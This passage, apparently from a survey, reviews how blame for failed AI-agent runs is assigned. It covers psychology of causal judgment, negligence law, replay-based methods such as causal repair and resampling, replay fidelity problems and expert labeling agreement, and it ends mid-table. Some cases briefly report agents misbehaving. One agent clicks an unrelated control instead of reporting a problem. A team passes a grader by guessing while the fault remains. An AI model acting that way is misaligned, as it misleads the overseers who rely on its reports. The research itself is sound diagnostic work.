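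Anyone who reviews failed runs is judging in hindsight. The refund agent uses an outdated policy on 40% of all its runs but on 69% of those that end in a wrong refund. The 69% figure is useful for guessing what happened in a failed run before reading the log. But how suspicious the agent should have been at step 2 should be judged by the 40% figure, because nothing had failed yet. Reviewers could reduce hindsight bias by also looking at some successful runs, without knowing which runs failed.

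### Intention and foreseeability

Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate events in sequences that ended badly. People rated intentional actions higher than unintentional ones for both cause and blame. They also gave higher ratings of both to actions whose results the person could have foreseen, although what someone could foresee doesn't change what their action did. A reviewer who thinks the agent should have seen the problem coming may therefore overestimate how much its mistake contributed to the failure.

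In those sequences the people acted independently. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which one person tells another what to do. In the main story, Adam instructs Ben to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. The 90 participants in the first study rated Ben as more of a cause than Adam (58 to 42, scaled to add up to 100) and slightly more to blame (54 to 46). American and British law, by contrast, generally treats the person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the killer.

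A second study, with 256 people, made the harm less direct in some versions. In one, Veronica survives the attack but later dies in a fall because of her injured leg. In these less direct versions, people rated both men as less of a cause and thought they deserved less punishment, but did not blame them significantly less.

The third study varied what the two men intended. When Adam had asked Ben only to "rough up" Veronica, 73% of participants gave Ben the maximum blame and 45% gave it to Adam. When Adam had wanted her dead, the blame given to the two men did not clearly differ. Ben's intention had no detectable effect on how people compared the two men, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. A fourth study found that intention mattered more than closeness to the outcome.

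Teams of AI agents often have this structure, with one agent giving instructions and another carrying them out. If people judge these agents as they judge Adam and Ben, they will tend to blame the agent that made the payment more than the one that told it how much to pay. That is only a guess, since people may not attribute motives to software in the same way.

### Does the order of the steps matter?

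Some studies find that people give more weight to the first event in a sequence, and others find that they give more weight to the last. *Relative importance of prior and immediate events* reports two experiments, with 170 and 206 students, in which earlier causes seemed more important. Lagnado and Channon found higher ratings for later events, and Cheung and colleagues found higher ratings for the person who acted second.

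Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed an explanation that could account for both patterns. People go through the events in order and ask how much each one changed the chance of the outcome, given what had already happened. Four experiments with college students supported this. For run 2, in which the agent also opened the wrong order (B), the calculation is:

| After | Chance of a wrong refund | Change |
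|---|---|---|
| start of the run | 46.4% | |
| outdated policy (A) | 80% | +33.6 points |
| wrong order (B) | 80% | 0 |
| skipped check (C) | 100% | +20 points |

The wrong order gets no blame for the failure because the policy had already spoiled the amount. If the agent had opened the wrong order first, the order would get 33.6 points and the policy none. Given the skipped check, either mistake was enough to cause the failure, yet they get very different ratings just because one came first.

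People seem to discount contributions that come too late to matter, but only under a condition that Spellman's account leaves out. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, invented a sport in which three athletes each score up to 10 points and their team needs 15 to qualify. When all three athletes scored the same, the 41 participants blamed the last one about 2 points less (out of 10) than her teammates if the team could no longer qualify by the time she started. If the team still could, they blamed all three about equally.

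In a second experiment, 78 people judged the same scores but were told that the athletes didn't know how their teammates had done. This time, people blamed the last athlete as much as the others. They had excused her only when she knew that her score could not change the result. By the same reasoning, they should not excuse the wrong order in run 2, because at step 4 the agent did not know that its policy was outdated.

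Even when the team had already failed and the last athlete knew it, people blamed her more for a low score than for a high one. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether a higher score from her would have helped if her teammates had done better. This resembles the degree of responsibility, which is 1/2 for the wrong order in run 2.

Spellman's account also has trouble with preemption. Gerstenberg and Lagnado mention a 2003 study by David Mandel about a victim who is given a lethal poison but dies in a car crash before it takes effect. The poison had already made death certain, yet people named the crash as the cause. People would presumably likewise name the overwriting in run 3 of the refund example, where the agent replaced the policy's wrong figure with another wrong figure.

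### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Negligence law separates these questions. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused harm. The widow's claim in *Barnett* failed only on causation.

The scheme can also clear someone who did cause the harm. Halpern gives the example of a pedestrian who is crossing the street legally, jumps out of the way of an oncoming car and injures a bystander. The jump caused the injury, but the pedestrian is not liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too.

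Suppose the shop tells its agent to use the policy in the folder, open the order that the customer names and run the check before paying. The scheme then gives these results:

| Step | Breach? | Cause of a wrong refund? | At fault for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| outdated policy, run 1 | no | yes | no |
| wrong order, run 2 | yes | yes, with the policy | yes |
| skipped check, runs 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |
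| skipped check, no other mistakes | yes | no, the refund is right | no |

In the last case, the reviewer should still report the breach. The agent will skip the check again, and next time there may be an error for it to catch.

### The same scheme for AI agents

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, turned the negligence scheme into a program that assigns fault among AI agents, robots and their supervisors. Each message between them has to list the earlier messages that it acts on and the effect that its author intends. There is also a register of duties, so the program can treat a required action that nobody took as a possible cause. It works in four stages:

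1. It checks whether each command's intended effect happened and contributed to the state that made the outcome bad. If not, it drops the command.
2. It applies Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause to the remaining candidates. Each gets a score of 1 divided by the number of events in the cause and its witness (the facts held fixed). If several causes include actions by the same agent, the agent gets the highest score.
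3. It runs the incident again without each cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls.
4. It checks which duties each agent had and whether it breached them. An agent is culpable only if it breached a duty and was also a cause.

In run 3 of the refund example, the first stage would drop the outdated policy because its figure never reached the payment. In run 2, each slip's score would equal its degree of responsibility, but the fourth stage would drop the policy error if the agent was following the shop's instructions when it used the page.

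Du and Chen tested the program on CulpaBench, a set of simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. An incident might begin when a robot comes within half a meter of a person. They measured error as the total difference between the scores that a method gives and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. These are averages over 300 incidents of each type:

| Type of case | Audita | Audita without duties | Language-model judge | One change at a time | Shapley value |
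|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two commands, each enough | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| same log, but the second command had no effect | 0 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| preemption | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| omission | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| chain of instructions | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the most informative pair because their messages are identical, but in the second a lock stopped one machine from acting on its command. A method that reads only the messages must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. The judge named one culprit, which was nearly always right in the second case and half right in the first.

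In the omission cases, a sensor detects a person and a supervisor should halt the robots but doesn't. The command that keeps the robot moving and the missing halt are both but-for causes of the failure, but only the supervisor breached a duty. If the duties are left out, Audita can't distinguish the two causes. In the chain cases, one agent introduces an error and the others pass it on faithfully. All the agents are causes of the failure, but only the first breached a duty.

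Du and Chen also tested 300 incidents that were nobody's fault. Audita blamed no one, but the language-model judge named a culprit every time, even though it could answer "NONE". In another 74 incidents, a robot started up during maintenance because the supervisor had not issued the required halt. The judge blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers listed the supervisor as a candidate. The study used open-weight models from 2024, and current models might do better at both tasks.

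Audita's perfect scores show that it computes its theory correctly, but they can't show that the theory is right about fault, because the "correct" answers come from the same theory. Du and Chen computed those answers with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, then kept only the agents that had breached a duty. Their program for doing this shared no code with Audita, and comparing the two revealed that Audita had been mistakenly dropping all halt commands, including some that caused harm through bad timing. The other methods were also at a disadvantage, since a judge that names one culprit can't match an answer that divides responsibility between two.

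Audita had no clear advantage over language-model judges when the correct answers came from people. On the Who&When benchmark, whose logs do not allow runs to be repeated, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the judges. It identified the right step 32% of the time, compared with 26% to 34% for the judges.

The benchmark's mix of cases also differs from that of real accidents. Du and Chen based the incidents on 42 public records of robot accidents. Eleven involved a single wrong command, and another eleven a missing safeguard. None involved overdetermination, in which two failures are each enough to cause the accident, so Du and Chen took that type from law and philosophy. The sample is small and covers only industrial robots, but it suggests that a reviewer should worry about omissions before overdetermination.

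### How often is the fault shared?

Du and Chen also studied a working team of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems. A planner set up the problem, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers generated three sets of 480 cases and introduced faults into some of them.

They report that 95–98% of the bad outcomes were joint, meaning that both a solver and the aggregator were causes. Their counts are 56 of 57 (98%), 43 of 47 (91%) and 39 of 41 (95%), so the range should be 91–98%. The total is 138 of 145, or 95%. A label that names only the solver therefore leaves out a cause in nearly every case.

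This result depends heavily on how they built the team. The aggregator had a duty to combine the answers in a set way, and doing so would have prevented nearly all of these failures. In a team without such a safeguard, only one agent would have been at fault for many of the same mistakes. The finding probably applies to other systems with a check near the end, including the refund agent, whose wrong refunds always involve a skipped check. Du and Chen found a hint of the same pattern in Who&When, where a verifier or coordinator stayed silent through the decisive error in 58.7% of runs and was not blamed, though staying silent is not necessarily a breach.

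On the mathematics team, the methods had these average errors:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| One change at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, knowing the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, not knowing the right answers | 0.159 |

Audita did slightly better without the right answers. The two versions differ mainly on honest mistakes, where a solver follows all its duties and reasons consistently but still gets the wrong answer. Only the version given the answers counts this as a breach. The correct scores, by definition, assign no blame to an agent that breached no duty, so they favor the version without the answers. With the smallest model, the Shapley value did better than Audita (0.041 to 0.111).

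Du and Chen prove that if agents can make honest mistakes that cause harm, no standard applied to the record alone can both clear every agent that did its duty and convict every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. An agent that makes such a mistake belongs to both groups, so a reviewer has to decide whether fault means breaking a rule or being wrong.

### The duties decide most verdicts

In another test, Du and Chen kept the causal facts of each incident the same and changed only the standard of duty. In 69.8% of cases, this reversed the finding on who was culpable.

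That figure depends on which standards they compared, but the refund example shows how easily it can happen. The agent is at fault at step 2 of run 1 if the shop's rule is "use the current policy", but not if the rule is "use the policy in the folder". In that case, the fault might lie with whoever left the old file in the folder, if that person had a duty to remove it.

The shop should therefore write its rules down before it examines failures. Otherwise a reviewer can always invent a rule that the agent broke, and hindsight will make the rule seem obvious.

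## How can the counterfactual be run instead of imagined?

The refund example is easy to judge because we know its equation and the chance of each slip. Someone reviewing a real agent knows neither, but she can often return the agent to its state before a step and let it act again, which nobody can do with a doctor or a driver. Such a replay lets her measure what would have happened.

### Replaying run 2

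Suppose the reviewer of run 2, in which the agent made all three slips, wants to test the policy error. She starts a fresh copy of the shop's systems, repeats step 1 as recorded and confirms that the results match the log. At step 2 she gives the agent the current policy instead of the outdated one. From then on the agent acts on its own, so this time it may open the right order, and it may run the check.

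One continuation can mislead, as section 2 showed, so she runs 100, and about 76 end in the right refund. For comparison, she restores the same state, has the agent read the outdated policy again, and runs another 100. About 20 of these end in the right refund. Like the placebo group in a drug trial, this second set shows how often the agent would have succeeded just by trying again.

### Three measures of one run

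Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call the difference between the two success rates "causal repair":

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The causal repair is 0.76 − 0.20, or 0.56, for the outdated policy and 0 for the wrong order. Step 6, the check, has no entry in the log because the agent skipped it, so the reviewer inserts it just before the payment. The agent then always succeeds. It never succeeds when it skips the check again, so the causal repair is 1 − 0, or 1.

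Shen and colleagues don't correct anything. They restart the agent from successive points in a failed run and estimate its chance of success from each. If V(hₜ) is the chance of success given the history up to step t, the loss at that step is:

drop at step t = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

Run 2 starts with a 0.536 chance of success. The outdated policy (A) cuts it to 0.20, the wrong order doesn't change it, and skipping the check (C) cuts it to 0. The drops add up to the initial 0.536, so each can be written as a share of the loss. The outdated policy accounts for 63% and the skipped check for 37%.

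*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) restores the state before a step and lets the agent decide again, without a correction or hint. The software can also force an action, change what a tool returned, edit the history or swap the model, but its search for the faulty step relies on this "resampling". If the run often succeeds after resampling, it was not yet bound to fail at that point.

| Step | Chance of success before it | After the recorded action | After a correct action | Causal repair | Drop |
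|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greeting (step 1) | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 | 0 |
| outdated policy (A) | 0.536 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.336 |
| wrong order (B) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| skipped check (C) | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Resampling a step means rerunning the agent from just before it, so the first column of figures gives the effect of resampling. The greeting scores as high as the outdated policy, and the wrong order as high as the skipped check. Shah's explanation is that an agent repeating an early, harmless step also gets a new chance at every later one. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the faulty step. Shah's rule is to name the last step at which resampling still makes a detectable difference. In run 2 this is C, because by the time of the payment no new decision by the agent will help.

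Whether an effect is detectable depends on the number of replays. If the reviewer resamples step 6 ten times, there is an 11% chance that the agent skips the check every time. She would then see no effect at step 6 and name an earlier step. Shah tested the rule on a small artificial model with a known answer, and it found the right step. For failures that need two mistakes together, Shah proposes the Shapley value instead. In a second artificial model, it gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the true total of 0.91. Neither test involved a real agent, so we don't know how well the rule works in practice.

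### Why the measures disagree

In run 2, A has the largest drop, but C has the largest causal repair and is the step at fault under Shah's rule. These results don't conflict, because causal repair compares the recorded action with a correct one, while the drop compares it with whatever the agent usually does at that point. In the refund example, the drop is therefore the chance that the agent would have got the step right multiplied by the causal repair: 0.6 × 0.56 = 0.336 for A, and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 for C. A's drop is larger because the agent usually reads the current policy but rarely runs the check.

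The drop therefore misses a mistake that the agent always makes, as do people who single out causes by frequency. Suppose the agent skipped the check on every run. Its chance of success would be 0.42 at the start and 0 after it read the outdated policy, so all of the loss would fall on A. Resampling step 6 would never change anything, so Shah's rule would also select A. The causal repair of the check would still be 1. A developer looking for a bad habit should use causal repair, since the other two measures can only detect choices that the agent sometimes makes differently. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes a zero at a step where the agent always does the same thing as "the absence of a measurement".

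Mahale also studies a fourth measure, which resamples one step but keeps the randomness in all later steps as it was. For the refund agent, this means leaving the later slips as recorded. In run 2, the measure gives 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.20 for C. In run 1, where the agent opened the right order, it gives 0.60 for A and 0.20 for C. The policy therefore gets the largest score, while the check is still the step at fault under Shah's rule.

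Mahale found the same split in a simulated agent with four steps. Two do nothing, one retrieves information, and the last is a tool call that usually acts on that information. Shah's rule selected the tool call in all 60 simulated runs, while the measure that keeps later luck fixed favored the retrieval in 52. Mahale doesn't treat either as mistaken. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, and the other measure finds the step whose own action made the difference. Anyone reporting such a result should say which of the two they were looking for.

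A score of zero also needs careful interpretation under the fourth measure. A scores 0 in run 2 because the wrong order was enough to spoil the refund, even though the outdated policy also contributed to the amount. In Mahale's simulation, the retrieval scores exactly zero on about one run in ten because its direct effect on the result cancels out its effect through the tool call.

### What happened when models proposed the repairs

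Canale and Soulis used causal repair to score how well language models diagnose failures. The failed runs came from agents in a simulated back office, where they paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and booked damaged stock. The simulation has no randomness, so a program could repeat the recorded actions and confirm that every result matched before making a change. A diagnosing model read a whole run, knowing that it had failed but not why, then chose one step and one replacement action. The program discarded or shortened free text, so the model couldn't pass advice to the agent. The original agent then continued the run five times after the replacement and five times after its own original action.

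The experiment included only failures that rerunning the agent seldom fixed. An agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeed in no more than one of five continuations from its first irreversible action. That left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the agents' success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest-scoring, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku gained 15 points when it could reason for longer. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because they combined several mistakes.

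The placebo was still needed after this screening, because replaying the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time without correcting anything. The placebo's causal repair was about zero, as it should be.

One failed run shows how much the result depends on which step is changed. An agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries, the last at step 42, and sent an email at step 43 that failed the task's requirements. When nine models each rewrote the email, the agent succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once when it sent the original. Another model changed the refund amount at step 42, and the agent failed all five times. It had succeeded three times out of five when it repeated the original refund and wrote a new email, so changing the amount lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points. Three models made the agent look up an order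 at step 34, which raised the success rate by 20 to 60 points.

Canale and Soulis accept repairs at different steps as equally valid. If an agent skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step can work. They say that an effective repair need not identify the root cause. It still has to be in a useful place. When they made GPT-6.1 Sol change the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. Always choosing the last step is therefore a poor way to fix an agent, even though it did very well against the labels that Naagarajan and Streif examined.

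Five continuations with the correction and five without are enough to compare models over 62 runs, but too few to settle a disagreement about a single run. In run 2, correcting the wrong order does not change the chance of success, yet a reviewer who ran five of each would see more successes with the correction about 34% of the time.

### Where coding agents lose their chance

Shen and colleagues applied their measure to real software bugs. Their main agent, which used an open model with 27 billion parameters, attempted each of 150 tasks eight times and succeeded in 68% of attempts. It nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on most tasks, so there was little to learn from them about where it went wrong. The researchers therefore took their failed runs from the 21 tasks it had solved two to six times.

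For each of 47 failed runs, they let the agent continue eight times from every fifth step (every tenth, late in the run). They then narrowed down where its success rate fell most and ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the loss in success rate. In the other 30, the success rate declined over many steps, so singling out one faulty step would misrepresent how the run failed.

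The largest drop came early, typically 28% of the way through, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In one run the agent was fixing a spacing bug in a plotting library. After step 5 it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. Step 6 was a harmless file search, the first action the agent took based on its mistaken belief that the fault lay in a different part of the library. After that step it succeeded in none of 32 continuations.

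Shen and colleagues also had four OpenAI models read each run and mark the first mistake. Three of them marked step 17 of the plotting run, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49, a test that passed. At 66% of the steps the models labeled across all the runs, the agent's chance of success did not fall. If we count each labeled step only once, the chance did not fall at 64 of 95 steps, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only 4. The result was similar for a weaker agent, whose chance of success did not fall at 63% of its labeled steps.

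Part of this gap exists because the labels and the curve measure different things. The researchers asked the models for the earliest action that was wrong given the evidence, whereas the curve shows where the agent did worse than usual. In run 2, the wrong order is a real mistake, but the chance of success did not fall there. Some small falls may also have gone unnoticed because the researchers often had only 16 continuations on each side of a label. Neither explanation helps someone who wants to use the labels to rescue runs, a use the researchers tested directly.

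They asked what would happen if the agent abandoned a run at a certain step and started the task again with what was left of its 100 steps. They first calculated this from the runs they already had. If the agent restarted as soon as a fresh start was at least 10 points more likely to succeed than carrying on, its expected success on the affected tasks would rise from 44% to 57%. If it restarted at the step a model had labeled as the mistake, its success would fall by 3 to 8 points, partly because the models also labeled mistakes in runs that were going to succeed. The calculation favors the measured curves because it assumes that they would never trigger a restart in a successful run.

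They then actually restarted the agent, eight times for each of 30 failed runs. It succeeded in 39% of these 240 attempts, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. The 26% may be slightly too low, because the researchers chose the restart points partly for their low estimated chance of success if the agent continued, but the gain is still large enough to take seriously. The restarts came after only seven steps on average, so the agent had most of its budget left.

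The shrinking budget also affects the curves. Each continuation got only the steps that remained, and 31% of continuations ran out. When the researchers gave ten runs the full budget at every point, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in only six of them. A late drop may therefore partly reflect that the agent was short of steps, rather than that it had just made a mistake.

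### Luck on a second try

*CausalFlow* leaves out the placebo. It tries three replacements for each step and holds the step responsible if at least one succeeds. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) this way, without subtracting the successes that would have followed the original step. If a reviewer applied this test to run 2 and let the agent redo its later steps each time, the wrong order would pass 49% of the time, and three new greetings at step 1 would pass 90% of the time. On three of CausalFlow's four benchmarks, which supplied 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted the results of the replacements and nothing was run.

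How much luck contributes varies widely between systems. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed runs in seven settings, each pairing an agent team with a set of tasks, with and without correcting small errors. In one mathematics setting, replaying the original step rescued 42.1% of failed runs, and correcting it had no clear further benefit. In two other settings, the plain replay rescued only 1%, while the correction rescued 42% and 47.2%. Corrections added 23 to 46 percentage points in four of the seven settings and had no clear effect in the other three.

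Successful runs can also fail when replayed unchanged. When Huang and colleagues replayed one web-browsing team's successful runs without changing anything, only 36.7% succeeded again. A reviewer who tested a supposedly harmful change on those runs would see most of them fail even if the change had no effect, and might blame the change.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, started with 536 failed runs by three kinds of agent team on web tasks. Rerunning the whole task from the start reproduced the same failure 68% of the time. Feeding the agents their recorded results up to the faulty step, then letting them continue, raised this to 81%. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once, even with the models set to behave as predictably as possible.

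In this study, rerunning the whole task three times produced a success in only 6.9% of failed cases, and asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes first did no better. In one case, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they couldn't get the weather records. On a rerun they guessed 30% from general knowledge, and the guess happened to be right. The grader accepted the answer, but the fault that had caused the original failure was still there.

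Luan and colleagues tested a single targeted change. They used software to look for suspicious behavior, such as an agent repeating itself, and instruct the agent to correct it at that point. This succeeded in 20.2% of cases, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random point. The random interventions lacked both the choice of step and the specific instruction, so we can't tell which made the difference.

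### A restored run may not be the same run

So far we have assumed that the reviewer can restore the state before a step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this assumption in an environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times and ran the same fixed program from every copy. The five copies of each state always behaved the same way, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

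The saved states omitted the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Each replay started from the same wrong position, so each met the same wrong tool failures. Saving the position as well removed every difference between the replays and the original run. Comparing the replays only with each other would have missed this error. Checking only the final grade would also have missed it, because the program retried any call that failed and the grade never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether the wrong failures would have led a language model to act differently.

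They want every replay study to report how often an unchanged replay matches the original run, and they found no such figure in the replay methods they examined. Canale and Soulis do check every recorded result before they intervene, and Shen and colleagues dropped a run at the first mismatch, leaving 70 of 94 runs. These checks cover the steps before the intervention, so they can't reveal a hidden difference that only matters afterwards.

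In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, using the exact code the agent had written. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches without the reset were trivial, such as different expiry times on login tokens. When they compared only the databases and test results, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to 4.

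In one run, both methods passed every check and produced identical database contents, but one had issued the same login token repeatedly while the other had issued a new token each time. Liu and Lu then logged out and tried the first token again. One copy rejected it, but in the other they could still use it to add a playlist. An agent could therefore succeed from one state and fail from the other, even though their database contents matched.

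Dropping the runs that fail to match would also leave a study with mostly short, simple failures. Under the recorded settings, all 41 runs with at most one login matched, but only 1 of the 30 with more logins did. None of the 20 runs that used several apps matched. When agents click through ordinary software, a replay can also get out of step if a window opens slightly late. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) retried such replays up to three times and excluded those that still failed.

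Live websites are harder to replay, since nobody can restore them to an earlier state. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests.

### The agent that continues

A reviewer who used a stronger model for the continuations in run 2, hoping for a cleaner answer, would get a result that applies to that model rather than to the shop's own agent. If the stronger model always ran the check, it would succeed every time after the outdated policy, with or without a correction, and the causal repair of A would fall from 0.56 to 0.

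In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) measured how much it matters which model continues a run after a repair. They took 60 failed runs by a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks and collected possible one-step repairs for each. They selected the best repair once by having the original agent continue five times from each candidate, and once by having a 14-billion-parameter model do the same. When the original agent then carried out the selected repairs, its success rate was 25 points lower with the larger model's choices than with those based on its own continuations. Even with twenty continuations per candidate, the larger model's choices were only about as good as those based on a single continuation by the original agent.

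The best place to intervene sometimes differed between the two models. In one run, the 7B agent's best repair was going to the fridge at step 0. The larger model succeeded from step 0 without help, and its best repair was the same action at step 20. In a set of 30 runs screened for useful repairs, the best place to intervene was the same for both models only 32% of the time. That is low even allowing for noise, since two separate batches of the 7B agent's continuations gave the same best place 62% of the time.

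Training the agent makes it a different agent for this purpose. After one round of training on successful repairs, the improved versions were even worse at choosing repairs for the original, losing 55 to 60 points. They no longer needed most of the help, so their results hardly distinguished good repairs from useless ones. A team that updates its agent after a failure should therefore replay that failure with the old version to find out what went wrong, and with the new one to find out whether the problem remains. The models in this study were small and mostly did household and shopping tasks, but the reason for the losses seems likely to apply to larger models.

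### Real payments and hundreds of replays

If the refund agent works on the shop's live systems, every replay that reaches the payment will send money, and restoring the agent's memory won't bring it back. The bank may not recognize the second payment as a duplicate, because language-model agents word their requests differently each time. *ACRFence* (2026) found that this let repeated actions get past software meant to catch duplicates. Several recent systems aim to restore agents safely, but according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, none removes the need to reconcile whatever has already gone out. Some effects have no remedy. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a file does not undo the disclosure of its contents.

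Most replay studies avoid the problem by using simulated tools, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. Another approach is to hold outgoing actions in a queue until someone approves them. This would suit the refund agent, since the reviewer could stop each replay just before the payment and read the amount.

The remaining obstacle is the number of replays. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 continuations for each failed run, or 15,576 in all. About 55 of the 331 only tested the models' labels. In simulations based on the measured curves, the other 276 found the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. Leaving out the extra continuations around the largest drop reduced the total to 147, but the method then found the exact step only 16% of the time. Starting the search from a language model's label didn't help either,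 because the label was almost never at a large drop.

A reviewer who only wants to test one proposed repair needs far fewer continuations. In run 2, she could run the agent ten times with the check inserted and ten times without it. She would see ten correct refunds with the check and none without it. Testing the policy error would take more continuations, because correcting it raises the success rate from 20% to 76%, which leaves some failures either way. Even with 32 continuations on each side, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

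## How reliably do people and language models name the faulty step?

Replaying a run hundreds of times is rarely practical, so most reviewers read the log and decide which step was at fault, or ask a language model to do so. Researchers test the models by comparing their answers with labels from human experts. When the two differ, the model or the label may be wrong, or both answers may be reasonable.

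### How experts label a failed run

Three experts labeled the Who&When benchmark in three rounds. They first labeled runs separately and flagged the labels they were unsure about, then settled the flagged runs together, and finally checked one another's work. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and initially disagreed on about 20%. The written guideline, reproduced in *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), warns against being "too strict" and allows "some subjectivity".

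Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, used a similar procedure for TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs by two teams of agents and a single coding agent. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random labeling. Before any discussion, it was 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step. The experts therefore disagreed about the step 36% as often as they would have by chance. If every mismatch counts equally, they agreed on at least 64% of the runs they had in common. The number of runs they had in common is unclear, because Chen and colleagues also write that they divided the runs among the annotators in this round.

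Experts agreed much less on MP-Bench, which was built from 289 runs and is described in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Three experts spent about 346 hours in total marking every step they considered wrong, explaining why and describing what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, a given other expert had also marked it only about 48% of the time on average. Disagreement between some pairs of experts reached about 60%.

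The experts could agree about the decisive error in a run and still differ about several smaller ones, so this result doesn't mean they disagreed about the decisive error in 60% of runs. The researchers also deliberately gave them no guidance on what a correct run would look like, so unsurprisingly they used different standards.

How much people agree depends on what they are asked to judge. *CatchBench* (2026) cites a study in which people sorted 8,509 steps into correct, neutral and incorrect, and agreed 89.1% of the time. This is compatible with the MP-Bench result because most steps in a run are sound, and people can agree about those while disagreeing about the mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, people classified the causes of failed software tasks and agreed almost perfectly (0.929 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). In *ATBench* (2026), which covers unsafe behavior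 by agents, people agreed on the detailed type of failure only 67.3% of the time.

### What the experts disagree about

Experts sometimes disagree about the correct course. In an example from In and colleagues, one analyst expects a team of agents to search the web first, while another thinks it may start by writing code, so they blame different steps in the same log. Experts could likewise disagree about whether the agent in the refund example should have checked the policy's date.

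Ma and colleagues looked for other reasons by reviewing 29 Who&When runs on general assistant tasks. They doubted the label in 14 of them. In nine of these the agents had made several attempts at the task, in five it was unclear which of two agents was at fault, and in seven the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

In one run, a team of agents made four attempts to find a web page. On the first, the browsing agent failed to scroll to the bottom of a page as instructed, and the benchmark labels this step (step 32) as the decisive error. On the second, the team tried a calendar, but the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. On the third, the team mostly repeated the first attempt but ended with the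 new idea of working out the page's address from a pattern. The team had just begun to try this when a content filter stopped it at step 92.

The team needed only one of its four attempts to succeed, so correcting the mistake in any of them might have saved the run. The but-for test therefore finds too many causes here, as it does in run 1 of the refund example, and the earliest-step rule selects step 32 only because that attempt came first. In run 2 the test finds too few, since correcting only the outdated policy (A) or only the wrong order (B) would not have helped. An annotator who has to name one step must choose among several steps that pass the test in the first kind of case, and between two that fail it in the second.

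In another run, step 24 is labeled as the faulty step, but Ma and colleagues found no obvious error there. If the mistake was failing to notice some clickable tabs, the agents had already made it at steps 12, 16 and 20. They had almost solved the task when they reached the limit on rounds at step 129.

A shared rule would remove some of this disagreement, but the benchmarks use different rules. TraceElephant's label is the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes a mistake and another has the job of catching it, the run is still recoverable until the second agent misses it, so Chen and colleagues blame the second agent. Applied to the refund example, where C is the skipped check and R is the overwriting in run 3, the rules give these labels:

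| Benchmark's rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When guideline: first mistake by the agent at fault | A | A | A |
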